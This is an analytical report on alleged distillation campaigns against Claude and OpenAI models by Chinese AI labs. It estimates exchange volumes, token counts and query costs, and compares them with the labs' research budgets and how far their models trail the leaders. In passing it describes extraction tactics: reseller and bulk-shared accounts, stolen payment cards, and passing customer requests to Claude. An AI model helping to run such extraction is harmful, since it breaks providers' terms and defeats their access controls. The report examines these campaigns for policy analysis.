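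On June 10 Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba. The letter, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, reports more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges and gave counts for four other companies.

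| Disclosure in 2026 | Attributed to | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Weeks to months | Over 13 million | |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Weeks to months | Over 3.4 million | |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Weeks to months | Over 150,000 | |
| Google, February | | | 100,000 | |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
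| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

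The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Excluding the June figure, the table totals about 206 million exchanges, almost three quarters of them Alibaba's.

Even if the later Alibaba figure includes all 28.8 million exchanges from the letter, at least 122 million exchanges remain for the eight weeks after June 5, or 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba's use more than tripled after the letter, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. The published figures fit both explanations.

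DeepSeek's figures changed even more. Anthropic's July count of its exchanges covers only two weeks but is 80 times larger than the earlier count of 150,000. In February, Interconnects judged that those 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model, which was reasonable given the count available then.

OpenAI's disclosures are harder to compare. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, accused Chinese companies of wide-scale distillation early in the year. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described activity dating back to the first week of July. OpenAI made a further disclosure on November 20. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI was acting against thousands to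 tens of thousands of accounts each week, and that the pace had risen sharply over the summer.

Those account counts are a poor guide to the volume of exchanges. The February campaigns averaged about 690 exchanges per account over their whole length. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account per day. Ten thousand accounts could therefore mean 7 million exchanges at the February average, or 60 million after a week at Alibaba's peak rate.

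### How reliable the counts are

All these counts come from the providers themselves. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the February and June figures are allegations that nobody has independently verified. Its total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts is the sum of those two disclosures. SCSP published this total in October but left out Anthropic's September figures, so it covers less than a quarter of the exchanges Anthropic had reported by then.

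Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records. OpenAI linked part of its September case to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with the firms they accuse. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for tighter chip export controls, and in its June letter it asked Congress to penalise the companies responsible.

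The US government supports the general charge. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names six companies, including StepFun, for which Anthropic has published no count. But it isn't an audit of the providers' figures, and some of its details are imprecise. For example, its list of models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 and V3 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

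The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The Chinese embassy called a similar White House claim in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. A Reuters report in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a less hostile private reply. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities* treated the June count as unconfirmed.

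The counts could be too high or too low. Resellers often carry traffic for several customers, and Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts it had linked to Alibaba, so the split between companies is less certain than the total. A company can also buy saved conversations that other people had with Claude. Anthropic says SenseTime did this and gives no count for it, because the original users made those requests.

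### How many tokens an exchange contains

Anthropic hasn't published token counts for these campaigns, so outsiders have had to estimate them. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and multiplied that by the 16.4 million exchanges of MiniMax and Moonshot in February, which gave an estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated 100 billion tokens for MiniMax by taking the low end of the same range and rounding the count down to 10 million exchanges, so its figure isn't independent support for the assumed range.

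The assumption is plausible for long reasoning answers. DeepSeek's R1 examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and the answers Thinking Machines Lab used came to about 20,000. But these campaigns mostly targeted agentic work, where one task can take dozens of exchanges.

Suppose a coding agent needs 50 exchanges to fix a bug. In each one the model writes 800 tokens, and the program it runs returns another 1,200. (These numbers are invented.) By the end, the conversation contains 100,000 tokens, of which the model wrote 40,000. However, each request usually has to include the whole conversation so far, so the model has also read

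2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 2.45 million

tokens of input. The average exchange is 800 tokens long if we count only what the teacher wrote, 2,000 if we count all new text, and about 50,000 if we count everything the model processed.

A student model learns mainly from the teacher's output. The table shows how much output each campaign would total at 800 tokens per exchange, as in the example, and at 10,000 and 25,000, as Interconnects assumed.

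| Campaign | 800 tokens each | 10,000 each | 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 0.12 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot, February | 2.7 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax, February | 10 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| DeepSeek, July | 9.7 billion | 121 billion | 303 billion |
| Moonshot, May to July | 18 billion | 230 billion | 575 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 121 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

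The highest figure is hard to believe as a count of teacher-written tokens, because it is a fifth of the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba used to pre-train its Qwen2.5 models. Alibaba's exchanges probably averaged far fewer than 25,000 tokens, or else most of those tokens were input.

The joint advisory also suggests shorter exchanges. It says six companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from several American models since late 2024. Read literally, that is on the order of a thousand tokens per exchange, close to the 800 in the example and far below Interconnects' range. The total is also surprisingly small, since Anthropic's count of exchanges for Alibaba alone implies 121 billion tokens at 800 per exchange and over a trillion at 10,000. The agencies may have used "billions" for any number above one billion, counted only text they could tie to training,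 or worked from older records.

NSA, CISA and FBI are more specific about Zhipu, which they call Z.AI, its international name. They say that by mid-2026 it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model. The 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu would contain 2.7 billion tokens at 800 tokens each, or 34 billion at 10,000. The lower figure fits the agencies' claim, but this is only suggestive because the two claims cover different periods and models.

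### What the tokens would cost

No follower has published a bill for these exchanges, so the estimates below use assumed prices of $25 per million output tokens, $5 per million input tokens, and $0.50 per million cached input tokens. Cached input is text the provider has recently processed and doesn't have to process again in full.

The simplest estimate charges every token at the output price. For Interconnects' range, that gives:

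- 150 billion tokens × $25 per million = $3.75 million
- 400 billion tokens × $25 per million = $10 million

If the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange include the input, this is the most the two February campaigns could have cost at these prices, because input tokens cost less than output tokens. If they are all output, the input is an additional cost.

In the coding agent example, most of the cost is for input. The 40,000 output tokens cost $1.00, and the 2.45 million input tokens cost $12.25 at the full price. With caching, the full $5 rate applies only to the 98,000 new tokens and the cached rate applies to the rest, so the input costs $1.67. A 50-exchange task therefore costs $13.25 without caching and $2.67 with it, or about 27 cents and 5 cents per exchange.

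| Exchanges | Coding agent, cached | Coding agent, uncached | 10,000 output tokens each | 25,000 output tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax and Moonshot, February (16.4 million) | $0.9 million | $4.3 million | $4.1 million | $10 million |
| Alibaba, May to July (151 million) | $8 million | $40 million | $38 million | $94 million |
| All five companies in Anthropic's September report (190 million) | $10 million | $50 million | $47 million | $119 million |

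(The last two columns leave out the cost of input.)

The length of the teacher's replies affects the cost most. Increasing it from 800 to 25,000 tokens multiplies the output cost by 31. In the example, caching reduces the total by a factor of 5, and a model at half the price would halve it. The date also matters, because the September counts are more than ten times the February ones.

Using subscriptions could affect the cost almost as much as the length of the exchanges. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. If each of the 3,500 accounts at Alibaba's peak had been a $200-a-month subscription, together they would have cost $700,000 a month. With metered use, a month of exchanges at the peak rate would have cost $4.8 million at the cached coding-agent price, or $22.5 million at 10,000 output tokens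 per exchange. The subscription estimate assumes that the subscriptions allowed such heavy use and that Anthropic didn't ban the accounts within the month. Nobody has published how the traffic was divided between subscriptions and metered use.

Some followers may have paid even less, since Anthropic says some of the accounts used stolen payment cards and credentials. Resellers' fees and the salaries of the people who write prompts and sort answers would add to the cost.

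US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Music Business Worldwide. That is far more than any plausible bill for the exchanges, and laboratories earn revenue from the exchanges that customers pay for. Losses that large would have to come mainly from business lost to the distilled models.

### The volumes beside known training sets

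Buying as much output as the R1 examples contain (4.3 billion tokens) would cost about $108,000 at $25 per million tokens, roughly eleven times what DeepSeek spent making the examples with its own model. Even if the buyer discarded three answers for every one it kept, the total would be about $430,000. The price of a dataset that size is a minor obstacle for a follower with a strong base model.

Olmo 3's SFT dataset is larger, at about 20 billion tokens, and Interconnects says that making it ten times as large would be very reasonable. Under Interconnects' assumptions about the length of exchanges, MiniMax and Moonshot had obtained 8 to 20 times as much text as Olmo 3's dataset contains by February. At 800 tokens per exchange, they would have had 13 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3 used. The February count alone therefore doesn't show whether the two companies had enough text for an ordinary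 SFT dataset. Alibaba's later count implies at least 6 times as much text as Olmo 3's dataset under any of these assumptions.

DeepSeek's February campaign looks different when measured in examples instead of tokens. Its 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of R1 examples, and Interconnects says that 150,000 samples are only a small start in training a language model. But OpenThinker-7B used 114,000 examples, and s1 and LIMO used about a thousand each. So 150,000 well-chosen answers could improve a particular skill, though they are a small share of what a developer would use to train a frontier model.

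For agentic skills, a useful example is probably a whole task, so there are fewer examples than exchanges. At 50 exchanges per task, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges amount to 260,000 tasks, and Alibaba's 151 million amount to 3 million. Both totals are still far more than the 43,000 tasks of that length that would fit into R1's token count.

Published Chinese research contains no sign of datasets this big. NDTV's version of the Reuters report is based on more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one of them, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them to make 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these examples to train Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Anthropic's figure for Alibaba is about 30,000 times the number of answers they selected. Companies have little reason to publish the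 size of a dataset collected against a provider's terms, so the lack of published figures is weak evidence against the larger counts.

### What the exchanges were for

All these comparisons assume that the exchanges ended up as training text, but many had other uses. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over 3 million exchanges made during ten days in June, and says most were for cleaning up text that Zhipu had already collected. In February, Anthropic described DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. A grade can be useful even if it is only a few words long, so a token count could understate its value. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software, which saves engineers' time but doesn't directly teach a model anything.

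Other exchanges began as ordinary customer requests. Anthropic says that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's replies as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Customers ask many similar and easy questions, so a million of their requests may teach a student model less than a million requests that a developer wrote to cover a missing skill.

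MiniMax's timing is the clearest evidence that the queries were meant for training. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that only needed a working assistant would have had less reason to switch so quickly.

Two exchanges of the same length can also differ in value, depending on whether the buyer gets the teacher's full reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a comparison missing from the experiments on open models. OpenAI trained two students from the same pre-trained model, one on exact reasoning traces and the other on what a customer normally sees: final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. The tasks were coding and defensive security. After SFT, the student with exact traces usually did better.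 After further RL, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, it was ahead only when both students could use the most computation OpenAI tested, and the other student did better with less. This is one company's internal study in one field, but it suggests that summaries can be useful training data, especially for a follower that can afford its own RL.

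Collecting a large number of exchanges doesn't guarantee a better student model. Interconnects says that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student unexpectedly worse, and that fitting Claude's answers into another company's training is a research problem. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the result also depends on how much compute the follower has for training. Anthropic says it achieved significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't give the number of exchanges or the size of the gains.

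## Company accounts: what catching up costs against what leading costs

A query bill of a few million dollars is large relative to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, the model on which it built R1, but tiny relative to the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. DeepSeek's figure covers one training run and OpenAI's covers a year of research, so the fact that OpenAI's is about 900 times larger has little to do with distillation.

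### What DeepSeek's figures count

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the GPU-hours for each stage of V3's training and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. DeepSeek later did the same in *DeepSeek-R1* for the work that turned V3's base model into R1.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
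| V3: SFT and RL | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3, total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1: training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making the SFT examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1, total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 is not the price of building R1 from nothing. R1 started from V3's base model, which had cost 19 times as much.

V3's reported GPU-hours are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict V3's training from its size, and got about 2.5 million GPU-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model, at about 6 million GPU-hours for roughly the same number of training tokens. Apertus took about twice as many GPU-hours as V3, but it also uses about twice as many parameters on every token (70 billion, against V3's 37 billion).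 The same guide puts OpenAI's gpt-oss at 2.1 million GPU-hours, fewer than V3. A final run costing a few million dollars is therefore normal for a model of this kind, and distillation isn't needed to explain the cost. Distillation might help explain why V3 performed so well for the compute it used.

DeepSeek says the V3 figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes staff pay. The R1 figure leaves out the trial runs DeepSeek did with a 30-billion-parameter model to prepare for the full-sized one.

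The cost of V3's teachers is harder to trace. V3's SFT set had 1.5 million examples. DeepSeek generated the reasoning examples using an internal version of R1 and specialist models that it had trained with SFT and RL. An older DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote the rest, and human annotators checked them. The reasoning data was valuable. Training V2.5 on it raised the model's score from 74.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500 and from 31.1% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench. Yet the V3 cost table has no separate line for the specialists or the annotators. Even within one company, a student model's reported cost can look small because its teachers' costs are recorded elsewhere.

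Developers commonly leave trial runs out of their cost figures. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the training of its 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, again at $2 per GPU-hour, and notes that this mostly reflects applying a recipe the developers had already found. Even with a known recipe, small searches add to the cost. For supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, which comes to about $74,000, compared with $18,000 for a single run.

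### Adding the price of distilled data

NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek obtained by distilling American models. That cost can be estimated with the price used for the query campaigns, $25 per million output tokens. If DeepSeek had, contrary to its own account, bought all 1.5 million of V3's SFT examples from a closed model, and they were as long as R1's, at 5,355 tokens each, the 8 billion tokens would have cost about $200,000.

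| What DeepSeek bought | Query bill | V3's total with the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $5.6 million |
| All 1.5 million examples | $0.2 million | $5.8 million |
| The same, discarding three answers for each one kept | $0.8 million | $6.4 million |
| Ten times as many examples, discarding at the same rate | $8 million | $13.6 million |

Buying the whole SFT set would have added between 4% and 14% to V3's cost. To double that cost, DeepSeek would have had to buy about 223 billion tokens, or 11 times the size of Olmo 3's SFT dataset. No provider has published a count on that scale for the period before V3's release. Most of the twelve teacher models that the agencies list for DeepSeek came out after V3 and R1, so the cost of their answers can't be missing from either model's cost figure.

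The agencies may instead use "true cost" to mean what American companies spent developing the teacher models. That would be billions of dollars, but DeepSeek avoided that expense rather than hiding it. If the complaint is that $5.6 million understates what DeepSeek itself spent to get to V3, the missing money is much more likely to have gone to research and test runs than to querying the teacher models.

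### How much of a research budget goes into final runs

DeepSeek hasn't published its research spending, but MiniMax and Zhipu, two other Chinese developers, had to disclose theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for Epoch AI, compares their disclosed spending with an earlier estimate of OpenAI's.

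The companies' documents give total research compute in money, but not the cost of each final run. Denain and Wu estimated that from the FLOP each released model needed:

Cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The peak speed is the number of operations a GPU can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Multiplying by 3,600 converts operations per second to operations per hour.

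DeepSeek published the GPU-hours and cost of V3's pre-training, so V3 can be used to test a cost estimate. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. The H800 chip has a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used, so the reported 2.664 million GPU-hours imply a utilisation of 23%. Someone who didn't know the hours would have to guess the utilisation. Denain and Wu allow 15% to 35% for pre-training and SFT, and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The ends of those ranges give a cost of $2.6 million to $12 million for V3's pre-training, compared with the $5.3 million that DeepSeek reported.

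The cost of RL is even less certain, because GPUs spend much of it generating text, which they do inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for RL in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. Using the appendix's range would roughly triple the estimated cost of an RL run.

To account for these uncertainties, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each repetition used one price and one pair of utilisation rates for all the models, so an error doesn't average out across a company's releases. If the true price was 50% higher than assumed, the share going to final runs would be 50% higher too. They also allowed for a delay of one quarter between spending and release.

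| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs, implied cost | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Other research compute per $1 of final runs | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation are probably higher. Experiments involve failed jobs and idle time, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Zhipu's total includes only computing services it bought from others, not hardware it owned, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

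OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute, but only 15 times as much on final runs. Dividing OpenAI's research spending by MiniMax's spending on final runs would give a ratio of about 157. Wildeford and Bearman come close to this kind of comparison in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, where they argue that distillation lets a follower skip research investment and cite $18 billion in research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. They concede that people dispute how much capability distillation transfers. The accounts of MiniMax and Zhipu do show that neither company skipped research, since each spent several times more on it than on the models it released.

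### Whether copying shows up in the accounts

A company that could copy everything from the leaders would need few experiments, because it would already know which ideas work at scale. It would put most of its compute into the final run. Denain and Wu therefore expect followers to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's 22.6% fits, but Zhipu's 12.3% doesn't clearly fit, since it is close to OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax also had the most exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure, but they consider three data points with wide error bars too few to draw a conclusion.

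Hailuo 02, a model that generates video, gives a more specific reason to doubt the link between MiniMax's share and distillation from Claude. It accounted for a large part of MiniMax's final-run spending. Denain and Wu estimate its training cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, which is similar to the other two companies' shares. This overcorrects, because the research total still includes experiments for Hailuo. Claude writes text, so its answers could hardly have replaced the video training that raised MiniMax's share.

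MiniMax's spending figures may also leave out some or all of the distillation for its M2 model, because they end in September 2025 and the American agencies date that distillation to late 2025.

Distillation could also raise or lower the final run's share. The share falls if teacher-written solutions let a follower shorten the RL in its final run, and rises if they let it skip experiments. A follower can also save on experiments without any teacher's output, by reading papers, hiring people from the leading laboratories, or learning that something is possible.

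MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) covers a period after the campaigns began. It reports research and development expenses of $296.9 million, up from $124.3 million a year earlier, and attributes the rise mainly to cloud services for training. MiniMax paid its 568 employees $68.9 million in total, so at least $228 million of the research and development expenses went on things other than staff. MiniMax may have got more from each dollar because of what it learned from Claude, but it didn't use distillation to spend less.

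### Epoch's several-fold estimate

Epoch AI asked whether followers can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute in the same essay where it guessed at a several-fold saving from distillation. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A follower can try to close the gap by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. Epoch expects the first two to do little to narrow the gap, because leaders can also invent methods and copy those that followers publish. The third, distillation, favours the follower more, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

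Epoch supports its guess with three comparisons, and each has a different weakness.

One is the conversion of the scores of DeepSeek's students into extra pre-training, which gave a far larger saving on MATH than on GPQA Diamond. The result depends on how quickly scores rise with pre-training. If a tenfold increase in compute normally adds b points, then a gain of g points is worth a factor of

10^(g/b)

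Suppose, using invented numbers, that distillation adds 20 points on each of two tests. If b, the number of points gained from tenfold more pre-training compute, is 20 on the first test and 8 on the second, the gain is worth 10 times the compute on the first and 316 times on the second. A huge factor may therefore show only that pre-training is a poor way to improve on that test. No developer would pre-train hundreds of times longer to get better at competition mathematics when RL is available. DeepSeek's own RL run brought the same base model to 91.6% on MATH-500, less than 3 points behind the distilled student.

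Epoch treats Olmo 3's sixfold saving in training tokens as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. But distillation may have contributed more than that if it also made up for other choices that were worse than its rivals'. The rivals used distillation too, as Alibaba had trained Qwen3 models on QwQ-32B's traces.

Late in training, a sixfold cut in tokens also raises a model's loss less than one might expect. The formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted for ordinary training predicts that a 32-billion-parameter model would have a loss of 1.73 after 6 trillion tokens and 1.70 after 36 trillion. These predictions are far outside the range of their experiments, but they suggest that modestly better data could make up the difference.

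OpenAI's "mini" models are the third comparison. Judging by their speed, Epoch thinks they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Style helps a model win such votes, as it did in the Alpaca and Vicuna evaluations, and Epoch notes that the mini models do worse on tests that need a lot of recalled knowledge. The comparison also lacks a control, which would be a small model trained without a teacher. That model might have lost little too, and only the difference between the two small models would measure what distillation saved.

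The three comparisons measure different quantities, since Olmo 3 used fewer tokens and the mini models have fewer parameters. Epoch wanted a student model that keeps about 95% of the original's performance across many fields, and none of the three comparisons tests that directly. Epoch calls its conclusion a weak guess, and this evidence can't support an estimate much more precise than "several-fold".

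A further problem appears when Epoch's two pieces of work are put side by side. The comparisons above concern the compute for training a model, while the tenfold gap concerns a company's whole compute budget. If distillation cuts a share f of research compute by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the overall saving is

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

| Share of research compute that distillation affects | Overall saving if s = 4 | Overall saving if s = 10 |
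|---|---|---|
| 22.6% (MiniMax's final runs) | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 3.1 times | 5.3 times |

Using a quarter of the compute for final runs would have cut MiniMax's research compute by only 17%. To reduce the total several-fold, distillation must also replace most of the experiments, failed runs and data generation. It can replace some of them. A company that buys worked solutions needs less compute to generate its own, and may not need to find out how to make RL work for a skill it can copy. But Epoch thinks followers will still have to build RL environments and run RL, and it cites MiniMax's and Zhipu's heavy spending on experiments as evidence that copying doesn't let followers skip them.

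### A ledger for a follower of MiniMax's size

The published figures are enough to draw up a rough budget for a hypothetical follower with MiniMax's $141 million of research compute. Its main language model is the size of MiniMax-M1, an open reasoning model that uses 46 billion parameters per token. It trains the model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as V3 was trained on. It also sends Claude 13 million queries, the number Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February, and gets 10,000 tokens back for each.

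| Item | How estimated | Cost | Relative to research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the main model | 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour | $9.3 million | 6.6% |
| Queries | 130 billion tokens at $25 per million | $3.3 million | 2.3% |
| SFT on the answers | Two passes over 130 billion tokens | $0.2 million | 0.1% |
| RL | MiniMax-M1's RL stage: 512 GPUs for three weeks | $0.5 million | 0.4% |
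| Other final runs, including video | The rest of the 22.6% | $21.9 million | 15.5% |
| Experiments, data generation and unreleased models | Everything else | $109 million | 77.4% |

(The queries come on top of the $141 million, and the other rows add up to it.)

The query bill is more than a third of the cost of pre-training the main model, so it would add noticeably to a figure like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, but it is small as a share of research compute. Under the other assumptions from the query campaigns, the bill ranges from $0.7 million for a coding agent with cached input to $8.1 million for answers of 25,000 tokens, or 0.5% to 5.8% of research compute. The RL figure is the most likely to be too low, because *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives it for a single RL stage, and RL on long agentic tasks costs more. Even twenty times that figure would be only 7.5% of research compute.

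At these volumes, query prices barely constrain a follower. If Anthropic doubled its prices, this follower's costs would rise by about 2%. A tenfold increase would matter, because it would bring the bill to $33 million, more than the cost of all its final runs combined. A much larger campaign would also matter. The highest estimate for Alibaba's campaign is $94 million, two thirds of what this follower spent on research compute, though Alibaba is a far bigger company.

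Queries that cost the equivalent of 2.3% of research compute are worth buying if they save slightly more than that elsewhere. A sensible company would therefore distil even if it expected only a small benefit, so a campaign of millions of exchanges doesn't show that the company expected a large one. Wildeford and Bearman describe the expected cost to the distillers as trivial relative to the value extracted. Their proposals, such as identity checks on customers and sanctions on resellers, would make access harder to get, which is a more promising way to limit distillation than raising the price.

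### Distillation and falling costs in general

Reproducing a capability also gets cheaper after a frontier model has demonstrated it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), from the policy institute RAND, attributes the fall in cost to better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge. In its framework, each actor weighs the value of the capability against the cost of acquiring it, so more actors find it worth acquiring as the cost falls. Measures that raise the cost, such as export controls or rules on cloud access, matter most for actors who see the value and cost as nearly equal, and the delay they cause is limited.

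Distillation fits this framework as one more thing that lowers the cost, and its effect can be expressed as time. If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor r each year without distillation, then a saving by a factor s is worth

log s / log r

years of waiting. The table takes a fourfold saving, in line with Epoch's guess, and three possible rates of general cheapening. The rates are illustrations and don't come from Sytsma.

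| Yearly fall in cost without distillation | Time that a fourfold saving is worth |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 24 months |
| 3 times | 15 months |
| 10 times | 7 months |

Distillation matters less the faster costs fall without it. A follower that loses access to its teacher model can also use more compute instead of waiting for costs to fall.

Measurements of followers' efficiency usually mix savings from distillation with savings from other advantages. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵, so DeepSeek got similar reasoning scores with about a tenth of the compute. Epoch calls the o1 figure speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent relatively little on the later stages. The ratio reflects DeepSeek's efficient architecture and later start, as well as anything its models learned from OpenAI's, and it doesn't show how much each contributed.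 For example, distillation could have saved a factor of 4 and the other advantages a factor of 2.5, but R1-Zero's results suggest that DeepSeek could have got most of the mathematical reasoning through RL on its own base model.

A case from biology comes closer to showing what a follower can do without a teacher. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and an academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design, because DeepMind didn't publish the details until the day RoseTTAFold's paper appeared. Epoch estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and the compute needed to close that gap is unknown.

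Better chips and published algorithms lower costs for leaders and followers alike, so they don't by themselves close the gap to the frontier. They let a follower afford to match last year's best models, but the leaders have moved on by then. Distillation from the newest models helps the follower much more than the leader, so it can narrow the gap as well as lower the cost. This works only while the leaders sell access to their best models, and Epoch points out that they could keep the strongest ones for themselves or selected customers.

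## Released models: how far followers trail on public and held-out tests

A follower's finished models show how close it has come to the frontier, however much distillation saved it. Outsiders can test many of these models because the leading Chinese developers have released them with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Most published measurements therefore compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. This only roughly matches a comparison of followers with leaders, because it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen 3.6 Plus and counts OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a follower.

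### Points behind and months behind

Analysts state the gap either as a difference in scores on one date or as a lag, the time since a leader first reached the follower's present score. The two measures can give very different impressions, as *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates. In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, nine points below the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. Its lag was 3.4 months, measured from when GPT-5.4 reached the same level.

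A follower can improve as fast as the leader without catching up. Suppose the best score rises by 1 point a month and a follower always stays six months behind. The follower is then 6 points short on every date. It reproduces only former frontier models, so anyone who needs the best model has to buy it from the leader. If the leader speeds up to 2 points a month, the same six-month lag becomes a 12-point gap.

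A follower that depends on a leader's outputs should trail by a steady lag, because it can't collect answers from a model before the model exists, and then it needs time to train on them. Epoch AI similarly argues that a follower copying a new method might need three months for the training run, even if it understood the method immediately. But a follower with less compute could also stay a constant distance behind, so a steady lag isn't evidence of distillation.

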